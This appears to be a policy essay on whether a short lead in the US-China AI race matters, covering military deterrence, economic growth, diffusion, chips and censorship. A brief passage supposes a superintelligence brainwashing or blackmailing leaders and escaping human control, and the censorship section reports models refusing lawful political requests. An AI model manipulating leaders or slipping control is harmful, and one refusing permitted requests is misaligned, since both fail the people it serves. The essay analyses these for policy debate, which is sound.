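Amodei's example was drones. A model could help them navigate, recognise targets and act together in large numbers. But as Bauschard points out, somebody still has to find the minerals, make the components, build the factories, organise the units and move the equipment to the war. Most of the largest models also run in data centres, so if the enemy jams a drone's radio link, the drone must rely on software that fits on board.

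Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold off Russian advances. Fearon expects AI to produce more advantages of this kind, but he thinks they would let a country seize or hold marginal territory, as new weapons often have. He also guesses that the technology will favour defence once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground and better surveillance makes them easier to hit.

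In the most dramatic scenario, AI invents a new kind of weapon. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes a "wonder weapon" that could override cyber defences, disable enemy command systems and outwit any opposing force. It quotes a comparison between the only country with superintelligence and the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

Fearon replies that coming up with an idea for a weapon is a small part of producing and using it. Even a brilliant plan for drone swarms would need production lines and thousands of decisions by people who disagree about money and priorities, and then the armed forces would have to learn to use the drones. AI can move faster where the hard part is a well-defined calculation, as with some new drugs, but most weapons are likely to take years to get from idea to use. AI-run factories might shorten that time, and Fearon thinks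 the country that gains the most military advantage from AI may be the one that makes its arms industry far more productive. Doing that depends on political and organisational skill at least as much as on having the best model.

### More AI systems or better ones?

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that running many more copies of slightly worse models would matter more than a research lead of a few months. The United States has about nine times China's compute, so Parrack estimates that it could run roughly nine times as many AI workers if the models were about equally good. That would be enough to set several AI defenders against each Chinese AI attacker.

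The extra copies help only if the model can sometimes do the task, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy. If a model succeeds once in ten attempts, nine independent attempts give a 61 percent chance of at least one success. The true gain is smaller because copies of one model tend to share blind spots, so their attempts are not fully independent.

Attacking a single target is also cheap. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, a thousand attempts on a network like Zero Energy would cost about $168,000. Any major government can afford that, so an opponent's ninefold advantage in compute would not stop a determined attacker from trying as often as it liked. Compute matters more in defence, because every hospital, power company and military base has software to check and repair. Parrack's claim holds up well for broad defensive work when countries have similar models. It is weaker for the hardest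 targets, where one new ability can beat any number of older systems, and extra compute doesn't help an army that has run out of missiles.

### Why nuclear weapons change the question

A nuclear state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb an attack and still retaliate. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) credit this capability with a central part in preventing total war between the United States and the Soviet Union, since whichever side attacked could expect to be destroyed in return.

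Before nuclear weapons, a country had to defeat an enemy's army to be able to destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear power can now destroy them without winning a battle. Fearon uses North Korea as an example. Its economy is tiny and its population is 7 percent of America's, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. America's enormous advantage in wealth and weapons hasn't forced the Kim family to give up its nuclear programme either.

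Fearon compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is closer to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may outlast the stronger one. Nuclear weapons therefore protect a country's distant interests less reliably than the things it cares about most. An American threat to risk Los Angeles is less believable when made to defend Taiwan than to defend California, so a Chinese lead in conventional weapons could matter a great deal over Taiwan.

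To remove that last protection, the leading state would need to destroy its opponent's nuclear weapons before launch or intercept them in flight. Rendall and colleagues note that several writers fear AI could make one or the other possible. AI might combine faint signals from sonar, satellites and radar to find submarines and mobile launchers, or direct a missile defence that intercepts every missile.

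### Finding and destroying the weapons

Fearon thinks neither is likely. A disarming strike has to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at almost the same moment. AI could help find these targets, but thousands of sensors, missiles and other parts would still have to work properly the first time, because nobody can rehearse the attack at full scale. No leader could know the odds of success, even if a very capable AI estimated them.

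He also draws on Edward Geist, whose book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) argues that combining so many uncertain sensor readings into one reliable picture may be beyond any possible computer. That may be too strong, because a problem with no efficient exact solution can have good approximate ones, which might be enough for an attacker. But the defender can keep making the problem harder by adding decoys, which cost much less than the weapons they imitate.

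American submarines could also hide in Lake Superior, and Russian ones in Lake Baikal, where enemy vessels cannot follow. A frightened state could place nuclear devices inside the attacker's country in advance. States already keep much of their nuclear equipment off outside networks. To protect it from cyberattacks, they could isolate it further and use printed code tables for messages that must go by radio.

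To be 90 percent sure of destroying all of a defender's 100 survivable weapons, an attacker would need about a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each one, assuming the outcomes are independent. If the chance for each is 95 percent, the chance of destroying all 100 is about 0.6 percent (0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times), and five weapons survive on average. At 99 percent for each, the chance of destroying all of them rises to about 37 percent. A smaller arsenal is easier to destroy completely. With ten weapons instead of 100, a 95 percent chance for each would give the attacker a 60 percent chance of destroying them all.

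The calculation assumes that each weapon survives or is destroyed independently of the others, which often wouldn't be true. For example, a new tracking method might have a 90 percent chance of working. If it works, the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each weapon, and if it fails, a 59 percent chance. Each weapon's overall chance of destruction is still 95 percent, but the chance that none survives is now about 33 percent instead of 0.6 percent. In the extreme case, where a single flaw exposes either every weapon or none, that chance is 95 percent.

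A nuclear power keeps several kinds of weapon so that a single breakthrough cannot defeat them all. A better way to find submarines, for example, would not help an attacker find aircraft in flight. If the attacker needed three independent breakthroughs, each with an even chance of success, it would have a one in eight chance of getting all three. A shared command system is the most worrying weakness, because a single cyberattack on it could stop submarines, missiles and bombers alike. A government that fears AI should therefore set up separate communications for each kind of weapon before it buys more warheads.

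### Stopping the survivors

Fearon thinks perfect missile defence would be even harder to achieve. A state defending its cities has to stop every weapon, while the other side can use decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably, or weapons that approach from partial orbits. It can also smuggle a bomb in. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields, and drug traffickers regularly get past well-funded border controls.

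But Fearon treats a disarming strike and a near-perfect defence as alternatives, and they would be far more dangerous together. Suppose a strike destroys 95 percent of the 100 weapons and a missile defence stops 90 percent of the survivors. Each weapon has one chance in 200 of getting through. If the failures are independent, the chance that none gets through is about 61 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for the strike alone and practically zero for the defence alone. This combination is the strongest argument for the fear, because neither part has to be close to perfect.

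It still leaves a 39 percent chance of losing at least one city, and nobody could have tested the figures behind that estimate. The attacker would also need several years to build the sensors and interceptors. An opponent that noticed could add decoys and new weapons. Russia, for example, worked on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it was worried about American missile defence. Such a buildup would create its own dangers, and even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quicker to fire in a crisis.

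### What if the AI is far cleverer than that?

Fearon's argument could fail if superintelligence found a method nobody has thought of. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders and nuclear officers. Rendall and colleagues think he discounts such possibilities too easily, since a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. They cite a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them.

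That is a fair criticism of anyone who puts the risk at zero, but it doesn't make a good case for racing. Fearon points out that if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, no government could safely be trusted with it, including one's own. Rendall and his co-authors doubt that humans would still control such a system.

History also gives some reason to doubt that a large technical lead makes rivals obey. The United States alone had the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949 and did not subdue the Soviet Union. The technology analyst Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence, much as others followed with the bomb. Sam Roggeveen, who quotes him, adds that it would have mattered enormously if Germany or Japan had built the bomb first during the Second World War. Coming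 second was less serious in the Cold War. The value of a lead depends partly on whether the countries are already fighting for survival.

Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, makes a similar point with Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in those wars and still did not get the governments it wanted. These examples show that conquering a country does not guarantee control over it. They are weaker evidence that the losing side would survive, because the United States chose to limit those wars, and an ally or a regime can be destroyed even if the victor fails to govern afterwards.

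### Months and years

A country six months behind in AI could suffer military harm. Its opponent could steal plans or shut down power and communications through flaws the country's defenders lacked the tools to find. If the opponent also had missiles in range and an invasion force ready, as China might over Taiwan, better targeting and a few days of broken communications could decide the opening phase of a war. Losing such a war could end Taiwan's independence, but it would not end that of the United States.

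Even that outcome depends on timing. The attacker would have to be ready to fight and use its advantage before the other side caught up or repaired the flaws. A lead gained a year before the invasion fleet was ready might be of little use.

Huge drone fleets, new classes of weapon and a far more productive arms industry would normally take years to build, so a lead in AI models would have to last for years or start to compound to produce them. Disarming a nuclear power would require all of these, several breakthroughs that may be impossible, and an opponent that failed to respond. Bessent's warning that nothing would matter after a Chinese victory fits this kind of loss, but a lag of months cannot cause it unless AI removes nearly every delay between an idea and a working weapon.

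Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, recommend preparing for this uncertainty instead of trying to win the race. They want the United States to become more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whatever course the technology takes. Better models would help with part of that work, especially securing networks, but would do much less to disperse missile launchers or fill ammunition depots.

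## Economic loss: growth, productivity and markets

Fearon guesses that AI's biggest military benefit may come from more productive arms factories. If so, economic growth matters for security as well as for living standards. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the White House's Council of Economic Advisers compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries grew faster than the rest, and asks whether AI will cause a second divergence.

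The comparison with industrialisation gives more reason to fear missing a technology altogether than to fear coming second. Germany and the United States industrialised decades after Britain and later overtook it. The countries that fell far behind had hardly industrialised, and neither the United States nor China is likely to go without AI.

### Inventing a technology and spreading it

One theory is that technology shifts economic power through leading sectors, the few new industries that grow much faster than the rest of the economy. The country that dominates invention in these industries earns high profits, which it can put into the next round of inventions before its rivals catch up. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, traces the rise of past dominant powers to "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading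 sectors". If AI works this way, most of the gain goes to the country whose companies build the best models.

Jeffrey Ding, the critic of Anthropic's two scenarios, thinks this is the wrong way to understand AI. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which almost every industry can use. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he argues that it is hard for one country to keep such basic inventions to itself, so the advantage goes to the country whose firms use them most widely. A small gain across many industries can add more to the economy than a large gain in one. For example, doubling the output of an industry that makes up 3 percent of the economy adds 3 percent to total output, while a 10 percent gain across industries that make up 60 percent of the economy adds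 6 percent.

Spreading a technology that widely takes a lot of people who understand it. Ding therefore puts more weight on schools and training systems that produce many competent engineers than on a few brilliant inventors. Ordinary firms can then hire people with the skills they need, and the makers of the technology learn what its users want. He also thinks markets spread such technologies better than governments do, because small and medium-sized firms have to find their own uses for them. Central planning can spread some technologies, such as high-speed railways, but the Soviet Union was slow to bring inventions it had pioneered into general use.

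Japan is Ding's main cautionary example. Many commentators in the late twentieth century expected its lead in semiconductors and consumer electronics to threaten American economic leadership. Instead, Japan's productivity growth stalled in the 1990s. Japanese industries that made information technology kept pace with American ones in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital), but industries that used the technology intensively fell far behind. For AI, this suggests watching productivity in banks, hospitals and building firms more closely than the sales of AI companies. Ding applies the same caution to China's electric vehicle industry, which is impressive but does little to transform other industries.

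His evidence covers only three industrial revolutions, and invention and use often go together, as they did in American computing. The two accounts imply different policies mainly when one country leads in invention and another in use. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the present contest in roughly those terms, with Washington betting on frontier capability and Beijing on spreading adequate AI through as much of its economy as it can.

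### Will AI spread like electricity?

Factory owners had to rearrange their machines before they benefited much from electricity. An AI able to do a whole job might not require a similar reorganization, since companies regularly hire skilled people without one. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Patel argued that people wrongly blame slow diffusion when the models can't do the work, since adding an AI is much less hassle than hiring a person. Amodei answered that adoption is fast but not infinitely fast, and that AI companies still have a lot of selling to do. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, which supports his claim that adoption is fast.

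The case for speed depends a good deal on whether Patel is right. Progress at the frontier could turn into growth within months if firms hold back from using AI because today's models make too many mistakes, but a better model will face the same delay if the firms' records are disorganized or a regulator has to approve the change. Giving the same model to many similar firms would help test this, since widely different results would suggest that the firms, rather than the model, are limiting growth.

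Ding suggests in ChinAI that AI may not noticeably affect national power for ten years or more. That seems too slow for software, where firms can switch models in an afternoon. It is more plausible for work involving patients, buildings or heavy machinery, since even a perfect AI would need robots or people for physical tasks such as laying pipe.

### How long an advantage has to last

The Council of Economic Advisers collects estimates of how much AI will add to output. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects about 1 percent after ten years, and Goldman Sachs expects 7 percent. The highest ten-year estimate, from a paper by Aldasoro and colleagues, is 45 percent. The earlier revolution in information technology added about 14 percent, by one estimate.

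These gains would change countries' shares of world output less than people imply when they talk of winning the race. The United States produces about 25 percent of the world's output. If it alone gained 7 percent, its share would rise to 26.3 percent. A gain of the full 45 percent would raise its share to about 33 percent.

An advantage in growth rates also has to last a long time, unless it is huge. The table assumes that the rest of the world grows at 3 percent a year and that America starts with a quarter of world output.

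| American growth per year | American share after 1 year | Share after 10 years | Years until America produces half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 25.2% | 26.9% | 114 |
| 8% | 25.9% | 34.9% | 23 |
| 30% | 29.6% | 77.4% | 5 |

A lead of a few months usually means a milder outcome, in which every country gets the same boost to growth but one gets it first. Suppose AI raises growth from 3 to 8 percent, and the rest of the world follows six months after America. America's economy ends up 2.4 percent larger relative to the others, and its share of the world economy settles at 25.4 percent. Each month of lead matters more if AI makes economies grow faster. If AI raises growth to 30 percent instead, the same six months leave America's economy about 12 percent larger relative to the others, and its share settles at 27.2 percent.

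Official estimates leave out the fastest growth scenarios, in which coming second would do the most harm. The Council sets AGI aside, but cites a 2001 calculation by the economist Robin Hanson in which AI able to do every human task raises growth to 45 percent a year, enough to double output in less than two years. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats the warning that such AI would bring explosive growth and a very different world.

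### Could one country outgrow all the others?

The research group Forethought examines that scenario in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which it calls speculative. It argues that a country today cannot simply spend its output on making more workers, but could if AI and robots did all the work. More output would buy more robots, which would produce more output, and growth would keep speeding up. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth that much.

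Forethought illustrates the idea with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's initial output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate equals k times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Suppose two blocs neither trade with nor copy each other, and start with 60 and 40 percent of world output, growing at 3 and 2 percent a year. The larger bloc has 69 percent after 20 years, 86 percent after 30 and 98 percent after 33. Soon afterwards the equation gives infinite output, which is impossible, so it can only describe the earlier stages.

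Trade makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States, with 25 percent of world output, could not do so if the other countries traded with one another. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already have that much, and the United States alone might reach about 70 percent if AI raised its output relative to everyone else's as much as the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's. China might also pass half if it led in AI.

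The leader would have to give up some income too, because no country makes everything it needs. To make advanced chips on its own, for example, America would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Forethought thinks a country might accept a large temporary loss if its economy were growing fast enough to recover quickly.

The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that other countries could copy American technology. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting technology that others had developed. If America sold its new robots abroad, buyers could take them apart to copy them, and if it sold access to its AI, rivals could train their own models on its outputs. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies could earn a great deal by showing German workers how to build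 advanced robots in German factories, but the robots would then be in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to block sales its own companies wanted to make.

A LessWrong forum commenter replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects fewer leaks once AI systems do the research, because no human would know the secrets and no human spy could work among the researchers. The commenter thinks even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps only months, could then outgrow the rest of the world, provided that nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This argument addresses spying better than it addresses ordinary trade, since a country has to sell its products abroad to earn money there.

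Outgrowing the world also conflicts with what America and China are doing. A country attempting it would keep its best technology to itself, but Sacks judges winning by how much of the world uses American AI, and Chinese companies give their models away. Forethought thinks the most likely route is for America and its allies to form a coalition and outgrow authoritarian states by extending today's chip controls. The coalition could then make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, where nearly all of the sun's energy goes.

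A country shut out in this way would lose an enormous amount. But that would happen only if the rival grew faster than any economy on record and kept its technology from others for long enough. Having the best model for six months does not guarantee either.

### What firms in the two countries are doing

Figures for American AI adoption vary several-fold because they measure different things. About 10 percent of firms were using AI to produce goods or services in September 2025, up from less than 4 percent in 2023, according to Census Bureau data cited by the Council of Economic Advisers. The payments company Ramp reported that 45 percent of businesses had paid AI subscriptions. Another survey found that 78 percent of organisations used AI in 2024. A firm where one manager pays for a chatbot would count towards Ramp's figure, but might truthfully tell the Census Bureau that it doesn't use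 AI in production.

Comparisons with China rely on rougher measures, which give mixed results. Ding notes that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has strong providers such as Alibaba. Many firms get their AI through the cloud, so this is a bad sign for wide adoption. But Graylin reports that China accounts for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations, and that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 100 million daily users. The robot figure includes machines whether or not they use modern AI, and the Doubao figure includes people chatting for fun.

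China's AI Plus programme aims to put AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government services, according to Chan. Its latest five-year plan gives special attention to robots. Unitree, one of the best-known Chinese robot makers, says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, a large number for this type of robot but tiny by the standards of Chinese industry.

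Neither set of figures measures how much more people produce. In May 2026, JPMorganChase found that the productivity gains needed to justify American investment had not yet appeared in economy-wide data. They may still come. The Council points out that firms bought much of the technology behind the productivity growth of the 1990s in the 1970s and 1980s. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever finds a profitable use for it, so the Council is less careful when it suggests that AI-related investment, which added 1.3 percent to American GDP at an annual rate in the first half of 2025, seems to rule out the lowest estimates of AI's effect.

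Much also depends on which industries gain. JPMorganChase thinks China's lead in robotics puts the country in a good position if AI helps most in manufacturing. America has more to gain from services, including health care, which makes up nearly a fifth of its economy. Kahl and Mitre say Beijing sees automation as a remedy for its ageing workforce. But two Chinese rulings have barred employers from laying people off because of AI. This may prevent unrest, but it will also reduce the savings from automation.

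### Revenue and prices

Chan notes that American companies earn far more from their closed models than Chinese companies do from their open ones. This is what the leading-sector account would predict. Chinese companies compete on price. Graylin writes that the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year of 2026 came within a few percent of the leading American ones but cost developers about a tenth as much to use. At that price, a Chinese company has to sell about ten times as much usage to earn the same revenue.

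In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese. OpenRouter lets developers move easily between models, so its ranking reflects developers who are unusually willing to switch. It also leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The ranking is good evidence that cheap Chinese models are useful, but weak evidence of who earns the most.

Chinese models may not stay cheap. JPMorganChase reports that the cost of keeping a model competitive has pushed some Chinese developers away from open models. While Chinese models are cheap, they hurt American companies that sell AI but help those that use it, so a Chinese gain in market share is not simply an American loss.

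### Using a model built abroad

A country that uses foreign AI models gains the value of the work they do, minus the price it pays. If a model saves a Brazilian firm $100 of work and costs $10 to use, Brazil gains $90. If only one company could supply the model, it might charge $80, and Brazil would gain $20. Forethought makes the same point in its example of German factories. A single American AI company could take most of the gain, but if several competed, much of it might go to the Germans.

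The user of an open-weight model can keep even more of the gains. The American coding company Cursor presented Composer 2 as its own advanced model, but Graylin notes that Cursor built it by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor therefore sells a product for which Moonshot did the expensive early work.

A country without leading AI companies still loses their profits, some well-paid jobs and the experience of building the next model. Its supplier might also raise prices or cut it off, which would give a foreign government political leverage. For most countries, though, using AI throughout the economy is likely to be worth more than the profits from selling it, unless a monopolist sets the price.

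### Money, chips and electricity

Frontier research and wide adoption need some of the same resources, and America and China are short of different ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* shows China slightly ahead in researchers, while JPMorganChase's figures show America far ahead in money and China ahead in electricity.

| Measure | What it counts | United States | China |
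|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, 2025 (JPMorganChase) | Firms' investment in AI | $490 billion | $98 billion |
| Venture capital, 2025 (JPMorganChase) | Share of worldwide venture investment in AI | 75% | 5% |
| Leading researchers (Council on Foreign Relations) | Share of the world's top AI researchers working for each country's organisations | 32% | about 37% |
| Electricity price, late 2025 (JPMorganChase) | National average per kilowatt-hour | $0.18 | $0.08 |

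A chip can train a new model or run an existing one for customers, but it can't do both at full capacity. The choice is hardest in China, which can't make enough advanced chips. Chan explains that Chinese factories lack the newest lithography machines and have to make several passes with older ones, which spoils more chips and raises the cost of the rest. The shortage holds Chinese developers back at the frontier, but it has also led them to build efficient models that are cheaper for others to run, which has helped adoption.

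Electricity is a bigger worry for America. China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and over four years it has added as much capacity as the American grid has. The gap in average prices overstates America's disadvantage, because companies can build where power is cheap, such as Dallas, where it costs 6 to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The wait for permits and grid connections is harder to avoid. Seven in ten Americans oppose AI data centres in their area, according to a Gallup poll that JPMorganChase cites.

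Some frontier spending supports adoption, since a data centre built for training can later serve customers, whose payments help fund the next model. But many ordinary firms mostly lack trained staff, usable records and managers with time to reorganise work, and another data centre won't provide those. If an American company slowed its frontier research, it could use some of the chips this freed to serve more customers. Where chips are scarce, that would speed up adoption for a while, but work on the next model would start later.

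### When a faster frontier helps

Developing frontier models faster helps an economy most when current models fail at a valuable task, a better model would succeed, and customers could use it without changing much else. Software is the clearest example, and parts of drug research may be another. Speed also matters to companies that depend on selling the best model, because they can charge a premium only until a competitor offers an equally good one for less. If AI does most work, including designing better robots and AI, growth could become so fast that even a six-month delay would be expensive.

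Most other industries currently adopt AI more slowly than laboratories improve it. A hospital that has not yet connected last year's model to its records gains nothing when a laboratory trains a better one. Graylin points out that some small Qwen models match the frontier of a year ago and run on an iPhone. A country a year behind would therefore still have good tools, many of them free, and its main economic risk would be failing to use them. Training more engineers and connecting power stations to the grid sooner would reduce that risk more than starting the next frontier model earlier.

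## Political loss: rules, dependence and repression

A country with good AI tools and a growing economy can still lose some of its political freedom if another state writes its rules or can switch off the systems it runs on. Anthropic expects the political system that builds the most advanced AI to shape the rules and norms for everyone else. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, said at an event covered in Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* that the winner "ends up building the AI rails for the world".

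Claims like these combine three fears: that China would set the rules, that other countries would depend on Chinese suppliers, and that AI would strengthen censorship and surveillance in China and abroad. Each outcome would require different things. For example, police need cameras and a population register to track dissidents, but these don't help a government get a treaty signed.

### Who writes the rules

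A country can spread its values by building the best AI only if other countries adopt its systems, the systems carry those values, and the buyers cannot or will not change them. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, doubts that this happens by itself. American engineers designed the internet to be open and hard to control centrally, but China, with help from American companies, turned it into a tool for censorship and surveillance.

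The comparison between AI and the internet has limits. Drexel grants that developers can build values into AI much more directly than into a network, by training a model to favour certain views. China also had the engineers and the money to remake its internet, which many smaller countries lack. But his example shows that inventing a technology doesn't determine how other governments use it.

International agreements depend even less on a short lead. The lasting controls on nuclear weapons, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and international inspections, came after the American monopoly ended, when the United States had to bargain with a nuclear-armed rival. Drexel thinks this diplomacy did more for the United States than its early lead did. China is already trying to shape the rules for AI, even though it is in second place. In 2026 it held a high-level meeting on global AI governance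 alongside its main AI conference.

A lead would matter more if governments had to accept the leader's rules to get its best model. Even then, a government that disliked the terms could use a rival's model that was six months behind. The leader could therefore demand only as much as a six-month advantage was worth to that government, which might be a lot for cyber defence but very little for translating tax forms.

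### Dependence on foreign suppliers

In August 2026, Huawei offered to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government within 12 months. The Next Web's *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* reports that the bid included 2,008 chips, together roughly as capable as a few hundred top Nvidia processors. Huawei and its partner iFlytek, a Chinese speech and surveillance company, also offered software that recognises people and vehicles using a national population database. Egypt's military would use the data centres too, according to Business Today Egypt's *Huawei pitches Egypt on AI data center with advanced chips* (2026).

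When the Trump administration learned of the bid, the State Department asked Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about a counter-offer. It was unclear whether the American version would restrict surveillance.

If Egypt accepted, it would need Huawei for repairs, updates and more chips, and Beijing could threaten to withhold them during a dispute. This would fail if Egypt had another supplier, and making the threat would put off Huawei's other customers. Egypt's communications minister, Raafat Hendy, plans five to seven large data centres, so this one need not dominate. iAfrica's *Egypt Plans Up to Seven ‘Mega Data Centres’, Targets Exports by 2030* reports that he considers absolute digital sovereignty unrealistic for any country. Brazil is hedging more openly by building one AI supercomputer with Chinese technology and another with American.

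So far, the United States has used this leverage more visibly than China. Egypt is one of about 40 countries that have needed American permission to import AI chips since 2023. When Malaysia announced a national AI system running on Huawei chips, the White House raised concerns and Malaysia distanced itself from the project. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) describes fears in Washington that China could obtain chips exported to the Emirates or use them through the cloud.

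In all these cases the leverage comes from chips, and a country doesn't need the best model to have it. China has also put pressure on the United States without using AI, and American leadership in AI did not prevent it. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV in September 2026 credits Xi Jinping with using China's control of rare earths, metals needed for missiles and drones, to make Trump retreat from very high tariffs.

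Users depend less on a model's developer if they can keep a copy of the model, as they can with open-weight models. An American company can cut off a foreign customer that uses its closed model over the internet, so closed American models give Washington more power over their users than open Chinese models give Beijing. This could change, since the best Chinese models are increasingly closed too. Users of an open model would also still depend on someone to supply a replacement when it gets old.

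### Censorship inside the models

Chinese rules issued in 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before they launch services that could shape public opinion. By November 2025, 611 services had completed mandatory registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time, and the others less than 3 percent. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. The gap in refusals was much smaller on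 less sensitive topics, which suggests censorship more than weak technology. However, Pan and Xu say they haven't proved that regulation is the cause.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this more precisely in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Chinese models refused 86 percent of the requests set in China and 24 percent of the same requests set in a foreign democracy. Moonshot's Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with organising a petition in a Canadian city but refused when the request named Chinese cities.

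The models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government. Earlier research on Chinese internet censorship similarly found that censors care more about collective action than about criticism. The difference between Chinese and foreign settings was much smaller when Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, partly because the models often gave evasive answers instead of refusing. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found few outright refusals from DeepSeek but many answers that left out critical material or adopted official language.

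A model's political caution can also be mistaken for safety. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help with information operations, and Chinese models complied less often than most Western ones. But the researchers also tested 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests, and found that censorship explained part of the low compliance of models from two Chinese laboratories.

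This censorship can harm people abroad only if it persists in other languages and after foreign developers modify the models. NIST, the US national standards institute, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English, and with few in Spanish or Arabic. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that denied the detention of Uyghurs and a model distilled from it that acknowledged the detention. But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 inherited its censorship. A foreign company that builds on a Chinese model should therefore test it for censorship.

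American models have absorbed some of the same bias. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes a *Nature* study that found millions of Chinese-language documents in a public training dataset and traced the influence of state media. When the researchers asked the same political questions in Chinese and in English, GPT-4o's Chinese answers were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84 percent of the time, and Claude Opus's were 88 percent of the time.

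Meta's Oversight Board tested ten models, nearly all American, on requests for political criticism. The models refused 34 percent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent of those about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi but wrote all five about Trump. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, refused nothing, so developers can avoid this disparity. An American lead in capability wouldn't remove it, because a more capable model can learn from the same propaganda.

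### The trade in surveillance

The best evidence on exports is about facial recognition. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the seller in 250 and the United States in 215.

Chinese and American sellers differed more in their customers than in their totals. The average autocracy or weak democracy made 2.2 deals with Chinese sellers and 0.8 with American ones, while the average strong democracy made 1.6 with Chinese sellers and 2.4 with American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest. They didn't buy more of China's other advanced technologies in those years, which suggests they wanted help controlling the unrest.

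These purchases coincided with a decline in democratic institutions, but that doesn't show that the cameras caused it. A government that is already becoming more repressive would probably buy surveillance equipment and weaken the courts at about the same time. The data also cover only the number of deals, not their size or how the police used the equipment.

### If China stayed six months behind

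China has been about this far behind for some time. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put the best model DeepSeek had published by April 2026 about eight months behind the frontier. Most of the political harms described above have happened anyway, or could:

| Harm | What it mainly requires | With China six months behind | What a Chinese lead would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| China shapes standards and treaties | Diplomacy, and widespread use of its products | Already trying | Better terms from governments that badly want the best model |
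| China pressures countries that use its AI | Control of chips, repairs and updates, and no rival supplier | Possible wherever its chips or data centres dominate | More customers, and a costlier switch to a rival |
| Chinese models spread censorship | Chinese law, and cheap models that people want to use | Already happening, unevenly | A wider audience |
| China sells surveillance abroad | Adequate recognition software, cameras and willing buyers | Already happening before 2021 | A better product to sell |

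Anthropic accepts part of this. In its bad scenario for 2028, China gains influence with models that still trail American ones. Faster American research would do little to stop that. Affordable American alternatives for countries like Egypt might do more, but The Next Web reports that an American programme to promote AI exports to poorer countries had produced no deals more than a year after its launch.

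### Could better AI make repression permanent?

The strongest reply is that today's surveillance is a poor guide to what AI will make possible. If AI replaced the people who carry out repression, as Anthropic fears, a ruler would depend on far fewer people who might refuse an order, and a mutiny would be much harder to start.

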